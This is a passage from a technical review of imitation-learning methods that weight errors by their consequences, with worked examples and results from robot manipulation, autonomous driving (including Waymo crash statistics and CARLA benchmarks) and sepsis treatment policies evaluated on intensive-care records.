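After a mistake, SCRIM has the cloned policy continue, still under attack from the adversary, whereas AggreVaTe has the expert take over. A mistake that only an expert could correct therefore gets a high score in SCRIM, which avoids AggreVaTe's problem on the narrow road. Continuing with the cloned policy also fits the version of the performance difference lemma that sums over the expert's states, so the recorded states are the right ones to score. Ciftci and colleagues use this version to bound the learner's extra cost. Apart from small terms, the bound is proportional to the average of C(s) times the squared error of the learner's action.

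The bound assumes that the risk of failure changes smoothly with the action and that the expert's action is the best among nearby actions. The first assumption is less plausible at a cliff edge or when a gripper just misses its object. The bound also applies to exact scores, not the learned estimates, so the researchers treat it as motivation for the method.

They tested SCRIM on four simulated tasks, with 100 runs per policy. Two rival weightings used a critic's estimates for actions across the whole range the robot can make. One measured how much these estimates vary, and the other measured the gap between the best action and the average one:

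| Weighting | Stack cubes | Turn a tap | Insert a peg | Hammer a nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |
| Variance over all actions | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Best action minus average | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |

Both rival measures barely changed the average because the spread of costs they measure includes actions the learner would never take. Turning the wheel as far as it goes would be disastrous on almost any road, so the cost of doing so doesn't help an engineer find where a slight error matters. These measures also need accurate estimates for every possible action, whereas SCRIM needs them only near the actions the policy takes. In the hammering task, SCRIM's score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before the grasp. The rival scores peaked during contact, when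 it was too late to correct the alignment. The rival measures still helped on some tasks, but their success on peg insertion fell from 26% to 10%, which cancelled most of the gains.

SCRIM failed to improve peg insertion for a different reason. The cloned policy was already accurate in the critical states, so reweighting had little error to correct there. Most of the cloned policy's attempts still failed, but reweighting can't add a strategy or a recovery that the demonstrations lack.

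Poor weights can be much worse than none. Weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object reduced average success to 2%.

The gains on cubes and hammering are too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain the gain on taps. Ciftci and colleagues chose how uneven to make the weights by setting a target for the effective sample size, between about 41% and 70% of the data. On cubes, success stayed between 84% and 91% for targets from 9% to 72%, so SCRIM's advantage there didn't depend on choosing a particular target.

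A separate test checked whether the scores identify the critical steps. When the adversary disturbed only the steps with the highest scores, success fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen steps reduced it by 1 to 6 points. Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps reduced it by at most 3 points. A critical state can therefore tolerate most small errors and still be vulnerable to a small error in a particular direction.

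On a real robot arm, weighting raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the gain on the cubes is five extra successes and could be chance. The gain on the tape is eight, which is less likely to be chance. The adversary needed 50 practice runs for the cubes and 150 for the tape. This is acceptable when the worst result is a dropped cube, but letting an adversary interfere with a car's steering in traffic would be too dangerous. Ciftci and colleagues also rebuilt the cube task in a simulator and trained the adversary there. The weights raised success in simulation from 40% to 66%, but the researchers didn't test the resulting policy on the real robot.

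SCRIM has two further limitations as a way of weighting mistakes. Its critic predicts only success or failure, so a dropped cube counts as much as a broken arm. High scores can also indicate a poor demonstration, such as one that leaves a cube balanced on the edge of another. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using the average score to find these fragile runs, but the same scores increase their weight in training unless someone removes them first.

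### Labels instead of weights

Giving bad actions almost no weight wastes information about what to avoid. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained on all the data and told the policy which actions were good. The system, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, repeats three stages:

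1. The robot attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. They can also take over to correct it.
2. A critic learns to predict the remaining cost from the robot's observations. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt adds a large penalty at the end.
3. The critic's predictions give each action an advantage, and a threshold turns that into a label of "positive" or "negative". The policy learns to predict the action from the images, the instruction and the label.

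When deployed, the robot always receives the label "positive". If the model has learned how the labels relate to the actions, it then behaves like the better part of its training data. Human corrections always get a positive label, on the assumption that the person acted well.

The failure penalty determines how much risk the robot should accept to save time. Suppose an action saves 10 steps but adds 1 percentage point to the risk of failure. With a penalty of 500 steps, the added risk is equivalent to losing about 5 steps, so the action is worthwhile. With a penalty of 2,000, it is equivalent to losing about 20, so the action is a mistake. But the label records only which side of the threshold an action falls on. An action that wastes a few seconds and one that ruins the task can both be labeled "negative", and a correct turn at a cliff edge gets the same label as a correct turn on the open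 road. If a model is too small to avoid every mistake, training on these labels therefore does not prioritize avoiding the worst ones.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data for all three. RECAP completed far more items per hour than either. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. PPO remained stable only when the researchers kept each update very small, and it performed poorly. This is useful evidence for labeling data rather than weighting it when training a large model, though it comes from one task.

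On two harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, learning from robot experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures compare the final model with the same model before it practised on the robot, so they measure the combined effect of extra data, human corrections and labels. In a more focused test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

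Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, one of several 2026 projects that built on this approach, found that it can lose information at two points. A small error in the critic can flip the label of an action near the threshold, and a label in the written prompt may have little effect on the part of the model that produces movements. They trained a classifier to predict the label directly and fed the result into every layer of the movement network. Both changes seemed to help. With 30 runs per policy, success at stacking bowls rose from 56.7% for the best earlier method to 70.0% with the new labels and 90.0% with both changes. Success at hanging a key rose from 33.3% to 40.0% and 56.7%. However, the training labels came from the time between two video frames, so a positive label means visible progress and doesn't reflect the consequences of a failure.

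Human corrections may also be less reliable than RECAP assumes. In *ROVE* (2026), operators of a humanoid robot often hesitated or pulled back when they took over. The method's critic applies a penalty of 500 when the operator begins to make real progress, so the hesitation before then counts as part of the failure. Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. A DAgger-style method that copied the corrections unchanged did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

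A robot that already works fairly well produces few examples of serious failure when it practices. *RePO-VLA* (2026) therefore deliberately caused slips and moved objects out of place, then recorded corrections from those states.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, combines weights and labels. It uses weights to train on good moments more often and a label to request good actions. It reports that these methods are very good at making a first attempt cleaner, but that recovering from a ruined attempt is a separate problem. The methods shift probability among actions the policy already produces, so they can't add a recovery that the policy lacks.

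*Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) uses weighting for robots that learn while they work. It updates the policy from stored actions, weighted by advantage, and doesn't use the critic's estimates for new actions that the current policy proposes. This protects the policy from bad estimates of untried actions, but the policy can learn about a dangerous action only after the robot or a person has taken it.

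### Learning costs from risky runs

All these methods need some measure of cost or progress, but sometimes the only information available is that certain runs were unsafe. A company might know which trips ended in an accident but not which decision caused it. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost from a small set of runs marked as risky and a larger set of unmarked runs, some safe and some not.

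SafeMIL draws K runs from the risky set and K from the unmarked set, then trains a cost function to give the risky group a higher total. The function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state. If a fraction α of the unmarked runs are safe, the unmarked group contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 99.6% when α = 0.5 and K = 8. Comparisons of single runs would be wrong much more often, because an unmarked run may be just as dangerous as a marked one.

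The learner then clones the unmarked runs, giving each run τ the weight

w(τ) = exp(−C(τ)/β)

where C(τ) is the run's total learned cost, with later costs discounted. This resembles advantage weighting, except that every action in the run gets the same weight. A careful turn early in a dangerous trip therefore loses as much weight as the reckless one that followed. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each action separately by one minus its learned cost. On the two tasks for which they report this comparison, it made little difference.

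The SafeMIL experiments used 50 risky runs and 200 unmarked ones for each of six simulated tasks. On three tasks where a robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, SafeMIL learned safer policies than all the rival imitation methods and still earned high rewards. Its safety was close to that of a reinforcement learning method given the true costs. On three navigation tasks with hazards, SafeMIL was the safest on one and competitive on the other two.

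These tests provided plenty of bad examples, since the risky runs came from the quarter of the data with the highest costs. They also treated all risky runs as roughly equal, and the theory behind the method makes the same assumption. If a few fatal crashes were added to a large collection of near misses, SafeMIL would learn only that both should cost more than ordinary driving, not how much worse a crash is.

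## Driving

Driving errors vary widely in their consequences. A car that drifts 20 centimetres within its lane usually needs only a small correction, but the same drift can be fatal on a narrow road with a lorry coming the other way. A learner that relies on a camera will also make some errors however much it practises. Driving therefore meets both conditions under which weighting mistakes by their consequences should help. But recordings of good driving contain almost no serious outcomes, so information about how serious each mistake is has to come from another source.

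### How seldom cars crash

Waymo's driverless taxis have covered 271 million miles with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers, or one per 260,000 miles, and 185 for Waymo, or one per 1.5 million miles. At Waymo's rate, a car that averages 15 miles per hour and makes five decisions a second would make about 1.8 billion decisions between injury crashes. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

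An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles, which implies only about 64 Waymo crashes.

Research datasets are far smaller. At the human rate, 100,000 miles of driving would contain 0.4 injury crashes on average, and about two-thirds of such datasets would contain none. Even a recorded crash shows the result of only one action in one situation. A simulator can replay the same moment with a different action without risking injury.

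### Penalties for collisions

One way to account for consequences is to add a penalty for crashing to the imitation loss. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, had about 60 days of continuous driving data with no collisions, so they created collisions by altering the recordings. Their network receives a top-down picture of the road and predicts the car's path for the next two seconds. In some examples, they moved the middle of the recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. Some of these paths run into other cars or off the road. Each altered example has a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network doesn't learn to swerve.

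The collision penalty is

(1/WH) Σ B(x,y) Obj(x,y)

where the sum covers all W × H pixels of the picture, B is the predicted probability that the car will occupy a pixel, and Obj is 1 if another object occupies it and 0 otherwise. The penalty for leaving the road has the same form, with off-road pixels in place of objects.

In a simulated test with a parked car in the way, a cloned network hit the car in about half of 20 runs. The collision rate stayed at about half when the researchers added the altered paths and the penalties, and fell to 10% only when they also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples. The penalties apparently had little effect on this test as long as the network also had to match the expert in every example. Some runs began too fast for any driver to avoid the parked car, so some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable.

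The final network drove far better than the cloned one, but it predicted the expert's path less accurately on 10,000 recorded examples. This is direct evidence that a learner can disagree with the expert more and still perform better.

However, the penalty measures overlap, not harm. Each pixel covers 20 centimetres of road, so a pedestrian occupies about six pixels and a car about 200. A path that runs straight over a pedestrian can have a lower penalty than one that scrapes the side of a parked car. The penalty also ignores anything that happens after two seconds.

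### Pricing every action in a recording

The closest relative of AggreVaTe in driving calculates a future cost for every action the car could have taken at each moment of a recording. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, assume that everything else on the road would have moved exactly as it did, whatever the car had done. Their method has three stages:

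1. Learn how steering, throttle and brakes change the car's position, direction and speed.
2. Work backwards from the end of each recording to calculate the cost of every action in every frame.
3. Train a policy that sees only camera images and the car's speed to choose actions with low costs.

Written in terms of costs, the calculation for frame t is

Q_t(s,a) = c_t(s,a) + γ V_{t+1}(f(s,a))

V_t(s) = min over a of Q_t(s,a)

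where c_t is the immediate cost, f(s,a) is the car's predicted next state and γ is a discount factor. Because the traffic is fixed, only the car's own state can vary. A table of 96 × 96 positions, four speeds and five directions covers 184,320 possibilities per frame. There are 28 actions, so the method can find out what a swerve into oncoming traffic would cost without anyone having to swerve.

The policy then minimises the average of Q_t over its own choice of actions, with an extra term that keeps its choices varied. This is essentially AggreVaTe's loss, except that Q_t is calculated with the best possible driving after each action instead of the expert's driving. The calculation also uses the recorded future of the traffic, which no real driver knows. It can therefore underestimate the cost of risky actions for a learner with only a camera, just as the expert's cost-to-go does on the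 narrow road with cliffs.

The training states come from recordings, but the table also has costs for positions and speeds that the recorded driver never reached. Chen and colleagues used these costs by adding camera views turned 30 degrees to each side and training on every speed in the table. This raised the success rate from 42% to 66% in dense traffic, in a town and weather that were new to the policy.

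The method took first place on the public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a score of 31.37. The previous leader, a reinforcement learning system, had scored 24.98 with 40 times as much data. The method completed 74% of its routes in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town under familiar weather, compared with 53% for an imitation system trained on the same recordings.

It did run more red lights than the imitation system in five of six tests in that town. The reward function gives a bonus for stopping at a red light but no penalty for running one, although it does penalize failing to stop in other places where the car should. This may explain the difference, since training on costs does little to discourage mistakes that lower the reward only slightly.

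### Adding reinforcement learning

Instead of calculating costs in advance, a learner can drive in a simulator and discover them. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with behaviour cloning on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy minimises

expected total cost − λ E[log π(a|s)]

where the second term is the usual cloning loss on the recorded actions and λ sets its importance. On familiar roads, the recordings supply most of the guidance. In situations the recordings don't cover, only the cost can guide the learner.

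The cost has two parts. One starts to rise when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and reaches 1 per step on contact. The other rises from 0 at a metre inside the edge of the road to 2 at a metre outside it. Everything else about good driving, such as obeying traffic lights, has to come from imitation.

Most recorded scenes are easy, so Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss if an existing planning program drove through them. They trained each method on the hardest 10% of scenes and tested it on separate ones. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road during a scene of about ten seconds:

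| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The combination was clearly best on the hardest scenes, where it had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over that method and covered less distance. This is roughly what one would expect if knowing the consequences of mistakes matters mainly in dangerous situations.

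The choice of training scenes also made a large difference. Behaviour cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest scenes when trained on all scenes, and on 5.79% when trained on the hardest tenth. Narrowing the training set further, to the hardest 1%, raised the failure rate to 7.66%. Selecting dangerous scenes is a crude way to weight by consequence, and it doesn't require a cost for each action.

### Handing control to the expert

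Another group of methods uses predicted danger to decide when the expert should take over. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict when the learner's steering will differ too much from the expert's. When it predicts this, the expert drives, and only those moments go into the training data. In a racing simulator with other cars on the track, the learner drove the test laps perfectly after three rounds. It also improved faster than a learner trained with ordinary DAgger on the same number of new examples.

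SafeDAgger's trigger depends on whether the learner disagrees with the expert, not on the consequences of the disagreement. In the experiments it compared only steering, so a learner that steered correctly towards a stationary car but failed to brake might not have triggered it.

Zhang and Cho suggested that AggreVaTe could use the same trigger, instead of a random time, to decide when the expert should take over. They didn't test this, but it would address one of AggreVaTe's main practical problems, which is that most of its cost estimates come from harmless moments. The guarantee would no longer apply directly, because it relies on sampling every decision equally.

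*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that the size of a disagreement is often a poor measure of risk. Its method requests help when a state is unfamiliar or when the learner seems unlikely to finish the task. It estimates the chance of success with the *learner* in control, so it accounts for the learner's lack of skill. On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained learner succeeded 73% of the time without help, compared with 24% for SafeDAgger. Removing either trigger reduced ThriftyDAgger's success rate to 49%. The comparison with SafeDAgger isn't entirely fair, because ThriftyDAgger's human helper took about twice as many actions per run. Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot routing a cable, but not on driving.

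In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use a driving simulator to compare triggers for requesting human help. In one case, a trigger based on uncertainty failed to request help when the car in front turned suddenly. In another, it requested help on a bend that the learner could already handle. Their own trigger learns a score of +1 for actions that differ clearly from the expert's and −1 for the expert's actions. It also passes high scores back to earlier moments, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human takeover cost and learning efficiency.

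This trigger measures disagreement again, so its success doesn't show that weighting mistakes by their consequences is better. It does suggest that a reliable measure of disagreement can be more useful than an unreliable measure of risk. All three methods influence training by choosing where to collect labels. Once collected, a label from a moment when a mistake could be fatal counts as much as any other.

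### Racing close to the limit

In racing, a good expert drives so close to the limit that a small error can put the car into a wall. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, added a penalty for errors that make a crash hard to avoid. Their loss for an action a is

‖a − a_E‖² − λ log p(s′)

where a_E is the expert's action, s′ is the state that a leads to, and p(s′) is the estimated probability that the car can still finish from there without hitting anything. With λ = 1, an action that leaves the car almost certainly safe (p = 0.99) adds 0.01 to the loss, and one that almost certainly dooms it (p = 0.01) adds 4.6. Two steering errors of the same size can therefore have very different costs if only one of them leads towards the wall. SCRIM's experiments on robot arms also found that the direction of an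 error matters.

The estimate of p comes from both successful and failed runs. Every state on a successful run must have been safe. States on a failed run are harder to label, because a car may drive well for most of a lap before it crashes. The method discards those that lie among known safe states and labels the rest unsafe. It therefore needs many failed runs, which a simulator can provide easily.

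Cao and colleagues compared this loss with DAgger's ordinary squared error. When following the centre of the track slowly, both learners completed 50 laps in a row, though the one with the penalty needed less training. When racing from camera images, the learner with the penalty completed 50 laps, while the other never completed more than 10. In theory, weighting should help with this kind of task.

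The safer learner took 5.67 seconds per lap, compared with 4.81 for the expert. Its training was unstable, and performance tended to peak and then decline, so the researchers stopped training near the peak. They expect the learner to do less well on a real car. The penalty does not distinguish minor damage from a serious crash, since p measures only whether the car can finish safely.

### Weighting rare actions

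Engineers sometimes give more weight to rare actions instead of costly ones, which is much easier because it requires only a count. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, tried this in CARLA with eight short training routes. They estimated how common each combination of steering and acceleration was in the recordings, and weighted each example by

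w = 1 / ĝ(a)

where ĝ(a) is the estimated density of the recorded action a. In a town that the learner hadn't seen before, the average driving score rose from 34 to 98 out of 100, and the number of red lights run per kilometre fell from 3.08 to zero.

These are impressive gains from about half an hour of driving, but the roads had no other vehicles or pedestrians. The main challenge was to stop at red lights and start again when they turned green. Both are rare compared with driving at a steady speed, but a learner that gets them wrong fails the route.

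In ordinary traffic, weighting decisions by how rare the action is can give very different results from weighting them by the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a recording has 10,000 decisions: 9,900 to continue straight ahead, 90 to brake and 10 to turn sharply in an empty car park. If each weight is 1 divided by the action's share of the recording, the weights are about 1, 111 and 1,000. If 50 of the decisions to go straight were made beside oncoming traffic, where a swerve would have been fatal, each would still have only about a thousandth of the weight of a turn in the car park.

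Rarity weights depend on the expert's action but not on the situation or the consequences of a wrong action, so braking gently in a queue gets the same weight as braking equally gently for a child. Rarity is a good substitute for consequence only when the expert responds to danger with actions that are otherwise uncommon. If the right response to danger is to carry on as usual, weighting by rarity reduces the weight of those examples.

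One could count rare situations instead. Lu and colleagues reason that dangerous scenes are generally less frequent, so they use predicted danger as a stand-in for rarity. But some rare scenes, such as a street with unusual decorations, are no more dangerous than any other.

### Traffic that doesn't react

The accuracy of a simulator's costs depends on how realistically its traffic behaves. Lu and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of other road users, who couldn't respond to anything new the learner did. If the learner brakes earlier than the recorded driver, a replayed car behind may run into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. The simulator then assigns the cost of a crash to what may have been a safe decision.

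In a sample of 40 failures by the combined method, 15 were collisions in which replayed traffic hit the learner's car after the car left the recorded path, compared with 6 out of 40 for imitation in a simulator.

Lu and colleagues limited the problem by using scenes of about ten seconds and by rewarding the learner for staying close to the recorded behaviour. Chen and colleagues assume that other cars don't react, which they accept is false, but their policy still did well in a simulator where other cars did react. False costs are most likely to change which action looks best in manoeuvres that depend on someone else's cooperation, such as merging into a busy lane.

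More recent systems generate the scene instead of replaying it. Goff and colleagues, who used a learned world model, argue that hand-built simulators are useful for testing but miss much of the complexity of real driving. A learned model can in principle predict how other road users would respond, but they used theirs to teach the policy to return to the recorded driver's path, not to weight its mistakes by their consequences.

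### Cars that won't move

If the cost assigned to a crash is too high, a learner may learn not to drive at all, since a parked car can't drive into anyone. Suppose a trip takes 1,000 seconds and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, and that cancelling it is as bad as losing 5,000 seconds. If a crash costs 100 million seconds, the trip has an expected cost of 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 seconds, which is less than 5,000, so the car should go. If an engineer sets the crash cost ten times too high, the expected cost rises to 11,000 seconds and the car stays parked.

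Milder forms of this appeared in tests by Lu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning alone covered only 71% of the recorded distance, and adding imitation raised the figure to 88%, compared with 98% for behaviour cloning. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. In one scene, the car trained without imitation slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind.

Bansal and colleagues found that their purely cloned network, trained without such penalties, also sometimes stopped behind a parked car and stayed there. Weighting by cost might even help in such cases if the cost includes delay.

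Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car drive significantly farther without making it much less safe, while a large one made it perform worse. This solution is workable, but it requires someone to decide how much risk a faster trip is worth.

### Who sets the costs

Suppose that waiting ten seconds behind a cyclist, instead of overtaking, lowers the chance of killing the cyclist by one in a billion. The wait is worthwhile only if a death is worse than ten billion seconds of delay, or about 300 years. People can reasonably disagree about this, and the passengers who save the time don't bear the risk.

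In the experiments described here, the researchers set the costs, often for reasons unrelated to ethics. Bansal and colleagues' penalty depends on how many pixels a person or vehicle covers. Lu and colleagues' cost function treats a metre off the road as twice as bad as contact with another vehicle, regardless of speed. Chen and colleagues left out an explicit collision penalty because rewards for stopping near other road users worked well enough. These choices are reasonable for training a research system, but they would be hard to defend as judgements of how much injuries matter.

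Ordinary imitation doesn't avoid the issue, since it in effect gives every mistake the same cost. Regulators and the public can at least examine and dispute an explicit cost. They can also check the results separately for each group of road users. Loupia reports that Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is greater for pedestrians and cyclists, which is useful to know whatever costs the company used in training.

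## Medicine

Some errors in medical treatment are easy to correct and others are permanent. A patient who gets slightly too little fluid can have more at the next check. But Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that too much fluid can build up in the tissues and later damage the organs. Weighting mistakes by their consequences should help most on tasks like this, where some errors are much more serious than others.

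Much of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the standard version of the problem. Each patient's record runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour blocks, so there are up to 18 decisions. At each one, the doctor chooses among 25 possible treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

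No hospital could run AggreVaTe as written on this task, because it would mean giving a patient one of the 25 treatments at random and then having the doctor take over. The nearest acceptable procedure is a trial that randomises treatment at several points in a patient's care, but it can include only treatments that doctors consider reasonable. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Smart Imitator* that such trials are expensive, complex and ethically difficult. Researchers therefore usually take costs from existing records, or from a model fitted to them. For example, *EHR-MPC* (2026) plans sepsis treatment with a "digital twin", a model that generates possible futures for a patient, but its evaluation still relies on records of what doctors did.

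### Why good treatment can look harmful

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Records can therefore make a good treatment look dangerous. In this invented example, the strong treatment saves lives in both groups:

| | Strong treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick patients | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 90 of 900 died (10%) |
| Sicker patients | 360 of 900 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
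| All patients | 365 of 1,000 died (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 died (14%) |

If a death has a cost of 1, the cost-to-go in the bottom row is 0.365 for the strong treatment and 0.14 for the standard treatment. This is an example of *confounding*, in which something that influences the choice of treatment also influences the outcome. If the records include how sick each patient was, an engineer can compare the treatments within each group. If everyone received the strong treatment, 22.5% would die, compared with 30% if everyone received the standard treatment.

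If the records omit the severity of each patient's illness, weighting by cost can be worse than plain imitation. A cloned policy would give each treatment half the time, regardless of the patient's condition, and 26.25% of patients would die. A learner that weighted the treatments by their apparent costs would shift towards the standard treatment, and its death rate would rise towards 30%. The doctors in the example, who could see how sick their patients were, lost 25.25% of them. AggreVaTe's random trial actions would avoid the problem because they don't depend on the patient's condition.

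Real records contain a lot of information about severity. Gottesman and colleagues used 47 measurements and other facts about each of 19,275 patients. But they note that no statistical test can confirm that a record includes every confounder, so researchers have to rely on doctors' knowledge of the disease.

An algorithm's summary of a patient's record can omit information even when the record is complete. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from them. When they repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments on average. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

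Records also lack examples of treatments that doctors would never choose. Nearly all of the sickest patients get aggressive treatment, and many of them die anyway. Gottesman and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. The algorithm's data included many bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost no cases where such patients went without it.

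### Testing a policy on old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives each patient's record the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/π_D(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/π_D(a_T|s_T)]

where π is the new policy and π_D is the doctors' policy. If doctors gave a treatment 20% of the time and the new policy would give it 60% of the time, that decision multiplies the weight by three. The weighted average of the patients' outcomes is then an estimate of the new policy's results.

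This corrects for differences in how often the two policies choose each treatment in the same recorded state. It can't correct for differences between patients that the state leaves out, and it provides no information about treatments that no doctor gave. Researchers also have to estimate π_D, since doctors don't choose treatments with known probabilities.

The weights multiply over the whole stay, so few records remain useful when the new policy departs from practice. If a policy always picks one treatment in each state, a record with even one mismatch gets a weight of zero. Suppose such a policy agrees with the doctor on 80% of decisions. If the agreements were independent, it would match all 13 decisions in a stay only 5.5% of the time. At 50% agreement, it would match one stay in 8,192.

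In Gottesman and colleagues' test on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 decisions, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

The patients who remain can be misleading. In one evaluation, a policy of never treating anyone seemed to do better than the doctors, because the only records that matched it came from patients well enough to go without fluids or vasopressors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem with a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so the evaluation would give almost no weight to those who died.

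Some studies use a simpler test, plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the two agree, the policy looks good. Gottesman and colleagues got this U-shaped curve for their learned policy, but also for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Patients who got high doses were sicker, so almost any policy that recommended low doses would appear to have found the safest treatment.

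Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do, with the aim of helping clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this approach for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. It builds candidate policies from a readable model of doctors' choices and evaluates them on patient records.

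### Medical dead-ends

Records may be more useful for finding treatments to avoid than for finding the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient may live for many more hours, but the doctors' remaining decisions can't change the outcome, just as nothing can save the car in the earlier example once it has gone over the cliff.

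To find these states, Fatemi and colleagues in effect give death a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. Let D(s,a) be the lowest possible probability of death after treatment a in state s, assuming the best treatment from then on. AggreVaTe's cost-to-go assumes that the expert takes over instead, so with these costs it can't be lower than D. A state is a dead-end if D(s,a) is 1 for every treatment. The rule for avoiding dangerous treatments is

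π(a|s) ≤ 1 − D(s,a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best care afterwards, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues prove that this rule limits every treatment in proportion to its chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death.

But the rule can't always be satisfied. If the only two treatments have D values of 0.6 and 0.7, the limits are 40% and 30%, which add up to less than 100%. In a dead-end, every limit is zero. The rule is therefore better suited to warning against particular treatments while safer ones remain than to choosing a treatment for a patient already in great danger.

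Fatemi and colleagues trained one network to estimate D and another to estimate R, the highest possible probability of recovery. If both were exact and every stay ended in death or recovery, D and R would add up to 1, so the second network provides a check on the first. The data came from 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, of whom 1,881 died. To make deaths less rare in training, they made sure each batch of 64 examples included two final steps from patients who died.

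A patient's state gets a red flag if the median D over all 25 treatments is at least 0.25 and the median R is at most 0.75. A yellow flag requires only a median D of at least 0.15 and a median R of at most 0.85. These thresholds are far from the values that would indicate certain death. The researchers chose them to balance missed deaths against false alarms, partly because networks of this kind tend to overestimate patients' chances. They warn that even a red flag doesn't prove that a patient is beyond help.

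In the test data, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments that patients who died were receiving 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of these patients, only about eight of 282, as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death. Nearly a third of the patients who died remained red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

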